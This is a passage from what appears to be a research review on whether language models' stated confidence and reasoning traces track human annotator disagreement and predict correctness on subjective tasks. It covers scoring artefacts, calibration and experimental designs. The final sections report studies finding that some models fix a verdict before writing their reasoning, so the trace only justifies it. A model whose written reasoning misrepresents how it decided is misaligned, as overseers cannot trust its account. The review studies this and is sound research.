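The items came from a hate speech dataset, a dataset of chatbot replies that people had compared for helpfulness, and GoEmotions, which the researchers turned into three yes-or-no datasets about positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. From each of the five datasets, they drew 1,000 items at random and another 200 on which people strongly disagreed. Each of those 200 had at least two dissenting annotators, who made up between a third and a half of the people who labeled it.

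Asking models to state a percentage worked much better than sampling their answers. It gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons and a smaller distance on high-disagreement items in 98%. The sampled answers were often nearly unanimous even where people were split, which is a reason not to use agreement among samples to predict agreement among people. But the comparison was unfair to sampling because the models were asked for the label most annotators would choose, and a model that expects a 60–40 split should then give the same label every time.

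The main result is that, on high-disagreement items, the percentages stated by verifiable-reward models were closer to the human shares than those of their preference-trained partners in only 18% of 50 comparisons. The per-model results show that a verifiable-reward model had to beat both of its partner's runs, one with written reasoning and one without, to count as a win, so the figure would be about 33%, not 50%, if all three runs were equally good. Verifiable-reward models won 22% of the time against the partner's run with written reasoning and half the time against its run without. Written reasoning helped the preference-trained models, bringing them closer to the human shares in 70% of comparisons on these items.

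The averages over all sizes, datasets and prompts give a more mixed picture:

| Measure | Preference-trained, no reasoning | Preference-trained, written reasoning | Verifiable-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random items | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.242 |
| Distance, random items | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.230 |
| Distance, high-disagreement items | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.255 |

Verifiable-reward models were at least as good as the others at identifying which items people disagree about, and they had the smallest average distance on random items. They did worst only on items already known to have high disagreement, where the test mostly rewards answers near 50%. The human share on those items always lies between a third and two thirds, so always answering 50% would give a distance of at most 0.17, better than all three averages.

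This interpretation fits the traces that Ni and colleagues read for 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1, trained with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek-V3, trained on preferences, gave very different predictions. V3 predicted the more even split on 87.5% of the posts. R1's traces tended to treat all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, perhaps because R1 was trained on problems with a single right answer, while V3's more often mentioned people's different backgrounds. On posts attacking "the left", for example, R1 reasoned that the left is not a protected group, while V3 reasoned that people on the left might be offended. R1's approach produces more lopsided predictions, which are more accurate when annotators agree but less accurate when they don't.

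None of the models predicted disagreement well. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences in human variance. DeBERTa-V3, a much smaller model trained on annotators' votes, reached 0.55 on hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. On chatbot preferences, DeBERTa-V3 reached only 0.02, while the best language model reached 0.23. Larger language models were usually better at predicting the majority label, but size helped much less consistently with predicting the shares of votes on high-disagreement items.

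Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Whenever a verifiable-reward model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. On high-disagreement items, extending the reasoning once reduced the distance in 60% of 40 comparisons, and extending it twice did so in 57.5%. Neither result was statistically significant.

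### How well the pairs are matched

Ni and colleagues paired models built on the same base model, but the paired models differ in more than the type of training. DeepSeek-R1 went through verifiable-reward training, but the four smaller models that represent this kind of training are distilled versions, which learned by imitating R1's output. Tülu 3.1, the partner of the smallest distilled model, had also been through verifiable-reward training. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model was built from its partner, a preference-trained Llama model, so that pair shows the effect of adding R1's style of reasoning to preference training.

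The instructions differed too. Every prompt included an instruction to consider possible disagreement, but preference-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were also told to focus on how clear or ambiguous the post was. The verifiable-reward models did not get that extra instruction. They also generated their predictions with some randomness, while the preference-trained models always chose the most probable token. That randomness could have made the verifiable-reward predictions noisier.

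The comparison between R1 and V3 is the most informative, and it doesn't follow the overall pattern. On high-disagreement items, R1 beat both of V3's runs in five of ten comparisons, though two of those wins were by only 0.001. The distilled models did so in only four of forty. Imitating R1's traces, or being smaller, may therefore matter more than the verifiable rewards themselves. Even comparing R1 with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards, because V3's training included reasoning from an R1 model and R1 later had some preference training. The study gives good evidence that this family of reasoning models predicts lopsided votes, but weak evidence that verifiable rewards are the cause.

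### Whether stated confidence follows disagreement

A model might also reveal disagreement indirectly, by being less confident when people are divided. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested this on a politeness task with individual annotators' scores. They compared 19 language models, which stated their confidence from 0 to 100, with decision models, which return a probability for each label without writing any text. No model's confidence correlated above 0.14 with the spread of the annotators' scores.

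This was not because the models were unable to judge politeness, since the language models had F1 scores of 45 to 68 out of 100, averaged over the three labels, compared with 33 for random guessing. Some were also well calibrated in general. Claude Opus 5 had a median calibration error of 0.066 across 15 social science tasks, measured against a single official label for each item. A model's confidence can therefore predict well whether its answer matches the official label without indicating how much annotators disagreed.

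The models reported how confident they were in their answers, not how much they expected annotators to disagree, and a model can be justifiably confident in a request's overall rating even when annotators disagree about it. The result is also only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because stated confidence is a self-report and the OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort.

### Training confidence to match the split

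*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* trains a model to match its confidence to human disagreement. The model gives a yes-or-no label, a short rationale and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. It first learns from examples in which GPT-4o, having seen the annotators' votes, explains the majority label and why people might disagree. Reinforcement learning then rewards good rationales and confidence that matches the votes. The confidence reward is the overlap between the model's probabilities and the soft label, so a low-confidence answer on the minority side can earn more than a fully confident answer on the majority side. For the refugee comment, "hateful" with a confidence of 1 earns 0.6, while "not hateful" with a confidence of 0.55 implies a hateful share of 0.45 and earns 0.85.

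For Qwen3-8B, the average distance from the human shares fell on all three tasks:

| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Majority labels only | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Examples with rationales and confidence | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Full method | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement in confidence came from examples that included suitable confidence scores. The full method, which also gave more weight to rationales on divided items and added the new rewards, improved confidence only slightly more. It also slightly improved label accuracy.

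A smaller distance does not prove that the model learned which items divide people. On average, 75% to 83% of annotators chose the majority label, depending on the task, so an overconfident model could get closer to the human shares just by learning to give roughly that level of confidence every time. The study reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, but these are between the model's shares and people's, not between their variances. A model can score well on them by getting the majority label right, even if it cannot tell a narrow majority from a large one.

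Tests on tasks the model wasn't trained on suggest that much of what it learned was general caution. After training on offensiveness, its distance on sarcasm improved from 0.423 to 0.265, but the correlation between shares rose only from 0.344 to 0.348. After training on sarcasm, its distance on offensiveness improved from 0.269 to 0.228, but the correlation fell from 0.577 to 0.532.

### Reasons for several answers in one trace

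A reasoning trace may contain information about disagreement that the final answer leaves out. In one question used in Chen and colleagues' *Threading the Needle*, Ash retakes a test they had failed and redeems themselves, and the model must say whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. DeepSeek-R1 answered "accomplished", but its trace also explained why Ash might feel relieved or proud. People who chose those answers might give similar reasons.

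Chen and colleagues extracted such reasons from the traces of R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They had a language model list the statements that supported or opposed each option, then replaced each statement with the closest matching passage from the trace, because the language model sometimes paraphrased or invented statements. Smaller models used these passages to rank the options from most to least plausible. The researchers compared the rankings with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

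Qwen2.5-7B's rankings came closer to people's when it was given the supporting passages from R1's traces. Tau rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on natural language inference, from 0.55 to 0.65 on questions about social situations, and from 0.54 to 0.61 on commonsense questions. On the inference task, the annotators' own explanations raised tau to 0.74. Matching the exact share of annotators who chose each label was harder, and the distance between the predicted and human shares on the inference task fell only from 0.278 to 0.260.

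Supporting passages were more useful than opposing ones, and using opposing passages alone made the rankings worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that models tend to be vague when they reject an option. If so, counting objections in a trace would be a poor way to measure how many people reject an answer.

The better rankings don't necessarily mean that the traces represent human disagreement. R1 is far larger than Qwen2.5-7B, and its reasons may only have revealed which answer it would choose. Moving the most popular answer to the top would improve tau even if the trace gave no clue to the order of the others. Chen and colleagues found that passages from traces worked better than explanations the models wrote separately for each option, but those explanations don't compare the options, so they may reveal less about which answer the model would choose. Also, the tasks involved inference and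 common sense, where people may disagree for different reasons than they do about hate speech.

### Trace length in content-moderation dilemmas

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took over the same decisions. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. In some pairs, both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, so participants could not choose just by picking the more offensive word.

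People took 31% longer on these pairs than on the others. The models' traces were also longer, by amounts ranging from 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Summaries of Gemini's traces suggest that some of the extra text was about the posts' topics, replies and numbers of likes, which Gemini mentioned more often when the offensive language was the same in both posts.

For individual decisions, the correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the model. When Davidson averaged both measures over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Grouping pairs at random did not raise it, so the increase was not just a result of averaging. Trace length therefore predicts which kinds of decision take people longer much better than it predicts how long one person will take over one pair.

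People might all think for a long time and then choose the same post, so slow decisions don't necessarily mean disagreement. Comparing the models' choices with people's gives more direct evidence. A model chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where its traces were shortest, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth where they were longest, not far above the 50% expected from random choices.

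This drop could mean that people are divided about the pairs with long traces, or that the model makes more mistakes on them. If a share *m* of people prefers the more popular choice and the model makes that choice with probability *q*, its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

$$qm+(1-q)(1-m).$$

A match rate of 55% could mean that people split 55–45 and the model always sides with the majority, in which case long traces would be a sign of human disagreement. But the rate would also be 55% if people split 90–10 and the model sided with the majority 56% of the time. Long traces would then be a sign of model error. Davidson's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because only one person judged each pair. People's slower responses make a close split more plausible but don't establish it.

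Trace length may therefore signal human disagreement even where it does not predict whether the model will match the majority, but this has yet to be shown. If a correct answer is one that matches the judgement of a randomly chosen person, Davidson's results already show that length predicts correctness, because models matched that person less often when their traces were long. A moderation team could use trace length to decide which kinds of posts need human review, but it would need several people's judgements on each post to tell whether the public is divided or the model is mistaken.

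## Explanations that lie in how subjective answers are scored, and their tests

When a model calls the refugee comment hateful and the answer key labels it not hateful, the model may have misjudged the comment, or the key may record a minority view. AUROC counts both cases as errors. The gap that Bhattacharyya and colleagues found between objective and subjective tasks could therefore come partly from the scoring, even if signals work equally well on both. They measured this gap for self-ratings, but the same arguments apply to trace length, token probabilities and any other signal tested against a key.

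### Disagreement limits the score

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of two kinds of comment. For one kind, 95% of people agree on the verdict, and for the other, 60% do. A model always gives the majority's verdict, and the answer key for each comment is the label of one random annotator. The model also has an ideal signal, which gives the exact share of people who agree with each verdict.

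The model is right on 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second. High-agreement comments therefore supply 61% of its right answers (0.95/1.55) but only 11% of its wrong ones (0.05/0.45). If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, there are three possibilities:

| Right answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Probability | Credit towards AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Low agreement | 0.545 | 0.545 |
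| The same kind as the wrong answer | The same kind as the right answer | 0.412 | 0.206 (ties count half) |
| Low agreement | High agreement | 0.043 | 0 |

The AUROC is only about 0.75. No signal could do better here, because nothing in the model or the comment reveals which annotator the researcher happened to draw. If the model is right at rate *a* on one half of the items and at rate *b* on the other half, the general formula for a signal that knows both rates is

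$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2(a+b)(2-a-b)}.$$

The limit depends on how much agreement varies between items as well as on how low it is. If 95% of people agreed about every comment, *a* and *b* would be equal and the ideal signal would have an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, using the majority vote of five annotators as the answer key raises the model's accuracy from 77.5% to 84% but the AUROC only to 0.80. With much larger panels the errors almost disappear, but the AUROC falls back towards 0.75, because the few remaining errors are on low-agreement comments, where the ideal signal gives them the same score as many right answers.

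This limit assumes that the model always sides with the majority. If it sometimes sides with the minority, it makes additional errors that a good signal could detect, so the AUROC could be higher.

### How label noise weakens an ordinary signal

Real signals are far from ideal, and disagreement weakens them too. Suppose half of a model's answers are really right, and a share *e* of the marks are wrong, at random. Let *A* be the AUROC the signal would have with perfect marks. When a researcher compares an answer marked right with one marked wrong, both marks are correct with probability (1 − *e*)², and the signal ranks the pair correctly with probability *A*. Both marks are wrong with probability *e*², which reverses the pair. Otherwise only one mark is wrong, the two answers are really of the same kind, and the signal does no better than a coin toss. Adding the three cases gives

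$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=0.5+(1-2e)(A-0.5).$$

If 20% of the marks are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.71.

A small amount of noise in the marks could produce the gap in self-ratings. If the objective marks were perfect, an error rate of about 8% in the subjective marks would account for the within-task gap of 0.027 in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' regression. The larger pooled gap for effort would require an error rate of about 22%.

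Marking errors lower the measured AUROC more when a model is usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time and 10% of the marks are wrong, half of the answers marked wrong are really right. A true AUROC of 0.85 is then measured as 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a model that is right half the time. Two tasks with equally careful annotators can have different measured AUROCs just because the model is right more often on one of them.

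Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a more general version of the formula that also covers unbalanced data. As long as the marking errors are independent of the signal, they pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5, but the best signal still ranks first, at least in large samples. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves a related result for training, that maximising AUROC on randomly flipped labels is consistent with maximising it on clean ones.

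However, scoring errors are often not independent of errors in the signal being tested. Santilli and colleagues scored the same models' answers to factual questions with seven different methods. When the methods measured how closely an answer's wording or meaning resembled a reference answer, answer length appeared competitive with other signals of correctness. When another language model judged correctness, which matched human judgement better, length ranked last among the signals. The similarity-based methods and the length signal were both sensitive to length, so their errors coincided. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' press headline task could have the same problem, because it scores headlines by their overlap with a reference headline.

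Disagreement among people isn't independent of the signal either if the model is less confident about contested comments. If the model also usually gives the majority's verdict, most of its mismatches with individual annotators will be on contested comments, where its confidence is low, so the signal will predict them well. Disagreement then lowers the AUROC by less than the formula implies, and may even raise it.

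Models seem to be only loosely sensitive to disagreement among annotators. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared this disagreement with several measures of difficulty taken from 29 models on three datasets. The measures correlated with disagreement, but the relationships were neither linear nor monotonic, so annotators did not always disagree more when a model was more uncertain. The models in the inference experiments were classifiers of about a billion parameters or fewer, and reasoning models may differ. But a signal that follows the agreement rate only loosely will score well below the ideal one, and human disagreement would explain only part of its low score.

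The easiest test needs no new model runs. A researcher takes a set of reliably marked mathematics answers and a subjective dataset that includes each annotator's vote. She pairs each mathematics answer with a random subjective item, then flips the answer's mark with a probability equal to the share of that item's annotators who disagreed with the majority. If a signal's AUROC on the altered mathematics set falls to its level on the subjective set, annotator disagreement is large enough to explain the gap between the two sets. The test is worth repeating with most of the flips on low-confidence answers, because real disagreement may be concentrated there.

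A result like that would show that disagreement could produce the gap, but not that it did. The reverse test is to keep only the subjective items on which nearly everyone agrees and see whether the AUROC rises. These items may also be more uniformly easy, which lowers AUROC, so the test works best when the objective and subjective items are similarly difficult.

### Several answers are acceptable

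A model asked ten times to name a river that flows through at least two countries might answer the Rhine four times, the Mekong three times and the Danube three times. All ten answers are right, but the most common one has an agreement score of only 0.4, which a model that was guessing could also produce. If subjective questions usually have more acceptable answers than objective ones, that alone will make agreement a worse signal of correctness on them.

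In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12,000 factual questions from six domains, including awards, rivers and mathematical concepts. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers. Questions within a domain share a template, such as naming one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers while keeping the type of knowledge the same. Ten experts checked the facts and added missing ones so that right answers would not be marked wrong.

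Fifteen confidence measures and nine chat models took part. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, were typical:

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence | Probability of "True" when checking its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 | 76.8 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 |

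As the number of right answers per question rose from one to six, the model became more accurate, but its repeated answers to the same question agreed less often. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. The drop in agreement was nearly three times as large for the 70-billion-parameter model as for a related 8-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates between them.

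Agreement also ranked answers less well when the researchers pooled all four kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.753, down from 0.802 on questions with a single right answer. To fix this, Wang, Ni and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled responses instead of counting how often the most common one appears. If a model gives the Rhine a probability of 0.4, the Mekong 0.3 and the Danube 0.2, the total is 0.9. A model guessing among dozens of rivers puts most of its probability on names that never appear in the sample, so its total is lower. This score had an AUROC of 0.767 on the pooled questions, which made up less than a third of the drop.

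Part of that loss comes from pooling questions with different numbers of right answers, since questions with six right answers have high accuracy and low agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also tests multi-answer questions on their own. It contains 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the third leaves out so much context that a sensible reply would be to ask what the question means.

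The study measured how much a system gains by rejecting the answers with the worst scores, on a scale where random rejection gives 0 and perfect rejection gives 1. Averaged over five chat models, the gain from using a measure of agreement fell from 0.511 on single-answer questions to 0.386 on multi-answer ones, and the gain from using the probability of the answer's text fell from 0.580 to 0.417. The gain from using stated confidence fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262, although stated confidence still worked well for GPT-4.1. All sixteen measures did worse on multi-answer questions on average. A small additional test found the same kind of decline in two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, for measures that don't need token probabilities.

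Missing context had the opposite effect on the scores. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and kept to it, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Similarly, a contested comment can look easy to classify if a model settles on one reading of "hateful" and repeats it in every run. These opposite effects make the scores hard to correct, because a subjective question can be both open to several answers and vaguely worded.

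Multiple acceptable answers are a good explanation for tasks such as writing a headline, but a poor one for yes-or-no verdicts. The refugee comment has only two possible verdicts, so their probabilities always add up to 1. Most of the subjective tasks in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study are multiple choice, so answers spread over many possibilities cannot explain much of that gap. In free-form writing, by contrast, any particular poem has a tiny probability, so the total over ten sampled poems would be close to zero however good they were.

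These studies vary the number of right answers in objective questions. The next step is to repeat them on reasoning models and include features of the trace. A model asked to name a river might list several that fit before picking one, which would make the trace longer without making the answer less likely to be right. If trace length loses as much predictive power on objective questions with several right answers as on subjective questions, then having multiple right answers is a plausible cause of the loss on subjective questions.

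Another test, clarifying the question, can separate unclear wording from lack of knowledge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced uncertainty most when the paper's method had attributed it to ambiguity, by 37% for Llama3-8B, and least when the method had attributed it to a gap in knowledge. Researchers could likewise tell a model which moderation rule to apply to the refugee comment, then check whether its signals predict correctness better. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a measure of ambiguity to the uncertainty score, which helps predict errors. Its method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, which may not exist for moral or aesthetic tasks.

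### The key reflects the wrong people

A model may have learned the judgements of one group of people while the answer key records those of another. The signal in its reasoning trace could then predict agreement with the first group well but perform poorly when tested against the key. Unlike random noise, these mismatches may fall on the answers the model is most confident about.

Suppose a model judges ten comments. One group of readers accepts the five verdicts with the highest confidence scores and rejects the other five, so the AUROC for that group is 1. A second group disagrees with the first about two of the ten verdicts, and the AUROC for that group depends on which two. It is 0.96 if they are the verdicts ranked fifth and sixth by confidence, and 0.71 if they are the two ranked highest.

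In Mukherjee and colleagues' study of judges, models' judgments of linguistic acceptability agreed with one another much more than with people's, which makes such a mismatch plausible. But this does not show that some other group of people shares the models' standard, because the models might share a tendency that no group would endorse.

Before choosing a reference group, researchers can check whether separate keys make sense at all. Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic for datasets in which annotators have judged one another's labels. If *V* is 1 when judge *k* accepts annotator *i*'s label for item *j*, their model is

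$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(V_{kij}=1)=\alpha+u_i^{\text{annotator}}+u_k^{\text{judge}}+u_j^{\text{item}}+u_{ik}^{\text{pair}}.$$

Each *u* measures how much an annotator, judge, item or pair of people raises or lowers the chance of acceptance. If most of the variation is between items, some items confuse everybody and a single answer key is reasonable. If it is between annotators and between pairs, some people consistently understand each other better than others do, and averaging their votes may hide real differences in viewpoint. Many tasks will probably show a mixture.

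The most direct test is to score the same answers and trace signals against several answer keys. The easiest key to try is soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each answer, so the score no longer depends on which annotator was picked. But soft labels come from the same panel, so they cannot correct for a panel made up of the wrong people.

Held-out annotators provide a human standard for comparison. With ten annotators, a researcher can build the answer key from five and score each of the model's verdicts by how many of the other five share it. If these scores predict whether verdicts match the key with an AUROC of only 0.72, then 0.68 is a good result for a model's signal. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate, so a very good signal could predict better than they do. Repeating the test with held-out annotators from different communities would show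 whether the signal predicts one community's judgement better than another's.

One person's repeated judgements can remove most of the remaining noise. A researcher asks the same person about each comment twice, some weeks apart, and keeps only the comments that get the same verdict both times. The model would need some examples of that person's earlier judgements to predict their opinion. If a signal predicts correctness well when answers are scored against keys like this, but poorly when they are scored against a majority vote, the choice of key is responsible. Choosing the people in advance is important, because a researcher who tries twenty groups on a small dataset will probably find one that makes the signal look good by luck.

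### The tasks differ in other ways

Benchmarks for objective and subjective tasks differ in how accurate models are, what answer format they require and how much the questions vary in difficulty. These differences, rather than subjectivity, may explain the whole gap.

The gap in difficulty between questions can change a signal's AUROC even when average accuracy stays the same. In the formula for the ideal signal, let *a* and *b* now be a model's success rates on the easy and hard halves of a test. With rates of 90% and 30%, average accuracy is 60%, and a signal that identifies only which half a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.81. With rates of 65% and 55%, average accuracy is still 60%, but the same signal has an AUROC of 0.55. Adjusting for average accuracy, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did, cannot remove this difference.

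Objective and subjective tasks also differ in the kinds of knowledge they involve. All three tasks that Bhattacharyya and colleagues classed as pure retrieval are objective, and failure was much easier to predict on these than on any type of reasoning task. They are only three of the 33 objective tasks, but their higher AUROCs raise the objective average by roughly 0.011, about two fifths of the within-task gap. This estimate is approximate because the figures come from two separate regressions. Rerunning the comparison without the retrieval tasks would give an exact answer.

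How widely a model spreads its ratings also matters, because a signal can't separate answers that have the same score. In the study, 37% of confidence ratings were at the maximum of 10. Confidence tended to have a higher AUROC on tasks where its ratings varied more (a modest correlation of 0.32). Effort ratings were at their most optimistic value only 6% of the time, and their AUROC showed no such pattern. If the gap between objective and subjective tasks were much larger for confidence than for effort on the same tasks, crowding at the top of the scale would be a likely reason, but in the pooled data the gap was larger for effort.

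A researcher can test all of these explanations by matching each subjective item with an objective one that has the same number of options and the same success rate over, say, twenty runs. The two sets then have the same accuracy, format and spread of difficulty. She should use separate runs for matching and testing, because an item may look easy in one batch partly by luck.

Matching on success rates may also hide the effect under study, because it treats human disagreement as difficulty. A 60% success rate on a mathematics question means the model gives different answers in different runs. On the refugee comment, the model may give the same verdict every time and match 60% of annotators. The two items have the same success rate, but agreement among samples can reflect the model's uncertainty only on the mathematics question. A better design matches the model's consistency and the annotators'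 agreement separately.

Researchers could also ask a model two questions about the same text. For the refugee comment, they could ask whether the writer wants the refugees to settle elsewhere, and then whether the comment is hateful. Both questions have yes-or-no answers and are about the same passage, which removes many of the differences between benchmarks. The factual question will usually be easier, so researchers would need some passages where the facts are hard to work out.

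### Which explanations would make the gap an artefact?

The gap is a measurement artefact if the signal would work equally well on both kinds of task under fair scoring. This can depend on what someone wants to predict. If a moderator wants to know whether a particular user will object to a decision, disagreement among users is a real limit on prediction, not a fault in the test.

| Explanation | What the gap would be | Finding that would refute it |
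|---|---|---|
| Disagreement limits the score | An artefact, unless the aim is to predict one unknown person's verdict | The gap is just as large on items where nearly everyone agrees |
| Several answers are acceptable | An artefact of a narrow key, or a real weakness of agreement as a signal | The gap is just as large when each question has only one acceptable answer |
| The key reflects the wrong people | An artefact if the model is meant to serve other people | The AUROC is equally low against every group and against individuals' stable judgements |
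| The task sets differ | An artefact of the choice of benchmarks | The gap is just as large between properly matched items |

The explanations can all be partly true, so a smaller gap after one correction would not rule out the others. Researchers would learn most by applying the corrections one at a time and then together. Any remaining gap would have to come from how models reason or how developers train them.

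### Calibrating without an answer key

Some researchers try to improve confidence scores without marking any answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a strong but overconfident model by comparing it with a weaker but better calibrated one. Base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or please users, are often weaker but better calibrated.

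One of their examples concerns an investment that may double in value. The strong model gives a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, so its forecasts average 40%. The weak model always says 50%, and we assume it is calibrated. The investment must then double in half of all cases, which contradicts the strong model's average. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction, measured by squared distance, raises the strong model's two forecasts to 20% and 80%. This improves its Brier score by 0.01, however the successes are split between the two groups.

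Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind is possible exactly when the two sets of forecasts could not both be calibrated. If the strong model had averaged 50%, both could have been calibrated, so no improvement would have been guaranteed. They tested the method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, using each base model to correct its instruction-trained version. Expected calibration error fell by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks.

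The method needs no answer key for the new questions, but it needs a reason to believe that the weaker model, which serves as the reference, is calibrated on them. Kong and colleagues show how the guarantee shrinks if the reference is only roughly calibrated, and they suggest checking its calibration on a small marked sample. Afrin and Shihab proved that any such guarantee needs a further assumption, which here is that the reference can be trusted.

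On subjective tasks, someone must also decide what the reference is calibrated to. A base model whose probabilities match the answer key of a science test may not match the share of people who find a comment hateful. A survey could serve as the reference instead. If it found that readers of a news site call 30% of its comments hateful, and a model gave those comments an average 50% probability of being hateful, the model's probabilities would be too high for those readers. The correction would depend on who was surveyed, and it would not help for a different readership.

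Better calibration would not necessarily close a gap in AUROC either. In the investment example, the correction adds ten percentage points to every forecast, which does not change their order and therefore does not change the AUROC.

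## Explanations that lie in how models reason and are trained, and their tests

Trace signals might still predict correctness less well for verdicts on offensive comments than for mathematics after a researcher corrects the answer key and matches the items for difficulty and format. The cause would then have to lie in the models. Poor judgements may not disrupt a trace the way wrong calculations do, or the verdict may be fixed before the model starts writing. Training could also teach models to settle on one answer, and the signals may only reflect what a model believes.

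### Poor judgements may not disrupt the trace

In the pens example, the model's first, wrong answer makes the trace longer and adds a hedge and a reversal. Now suppose the model is judging a comment that wishes refugees would settle elsewhere. It reasons that the comment excludes refugees because of their origin and is therefore hateful. If the label in the answer key is "not hateful", the model is wrong, but no step in its argument has visibly failed. An argument that started from the absence of insults would reach the opposite verdict just as smoothly.

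Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, found many traces like this. They had models label short texts with the emotions or moral concerns they express. Checking by hand, they judged 90% to 99% of the traces from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B to be relevant and plausible. Yet the models routinely missed sarcasm, and their labels matched people's poorly. A reader would have found few signs of these problems in the traces.

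If this is why signals do worse on subjective tasks, the gap should be largest for signals that depend on signs of trouble in the trace, such as length and restarts, and smaller for a probe that uses only the question. Trace signals should also do poorly on factual recall, which has an answer key but gives the model little to check as it reasons. The results for Qwen3-8B loosely fit this, since trace length predicted correctness a little better in science than in subjects such as law and history.

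However, checkable errors don't always disrupt a trace either. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that recommends walking to a car wash. Its reasoning is careful and consistent but never establishes how the car will get there. Hard judgements can also lengthen a trace, as in Davidson's moderation experiment when both posts were equally offensive. Objective and subjective tasks probably differ only in how often errors show in the trace.

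An explicit rubric could supply the missing checks. A researcher could tell the model to label a comment hateful only if it insults or threatens people because of their origin, religion or another listed characteristic. A model that first called the refugee comment hateful could then look for an insult or threat, find none and change its answer. If missing checks make length and restarts weaker predictors of correctness, both should predict it better with the rubric.

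But a rubric also makes annotators agree more, and fewer grading errors would raise AUROC even if the traces stayed the same. To control for this, the researcher needs a second rubric of similar length with nothing definite to check, such as an instruction to weigh the comment's tone, context and likely effect on readers. Separate panels would build an answer key under each rubric, and the researcher would select comments so that annotator agreement and model accuracy were equal under both. If restarts had a higher AUROC under the checkable rubric, that would support the explanation. But if a probe given only the question improved just as much, the rubric would probably have changed which comments were difficult.

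### The model may choose its verdict before it writes

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model has determined it before its chain of thought begins. If most verdicts on subjective items are pre-committed, the trace only justifies them. Its length may then reflect how hard the justification was to write, which may have little to do with whether the verdict matches the answer key.

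The best-known evidence comes from a September 2024 paper by Chochlakis and colleagues. They gave six models worked examples, each with a text, an expert's reasoning and the right labels. They then shuffled the reasoning and labels so that each text came with ones from unrelated texts. A model given shuffled examples has to rely mostly on its prior, meaning whatever it already associates with the task.

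The shuffling made surprisingly little difference to the larger models. The labels they gave with proper examples were closer to the labels they gave with shuffled examples than to the human labels. This tended to hold even when the shuffled examples contained no reasoning. Written reasoning greatly improved the smallest model's emotion labels, but it barely improved the larger models' emotion labels and didn't improve any model's labels for moral concerns.

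This is suggestive, but the study used only 100 texts for each task, and none of its models had reasoning training. It also mainly tested whether the examples changed a model's labels, and a model could ignore the examples and still work through each new text properly. The similarity between labels with and without reasoning is more direct evidence, although a model can reach the same label in two different ways.

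Later studies give partial support. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) surveyed models' preferences, opinions and beliefs and found that extra reasoning brought only limited gains in reliability, neutrality and consistency. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models' hidden states partly encoded biased answers before the reasoning began. But in Du and colleagues' experiment with moral stories, when the prompt contained no hint, most verdicts depended on at least one step of the trace.

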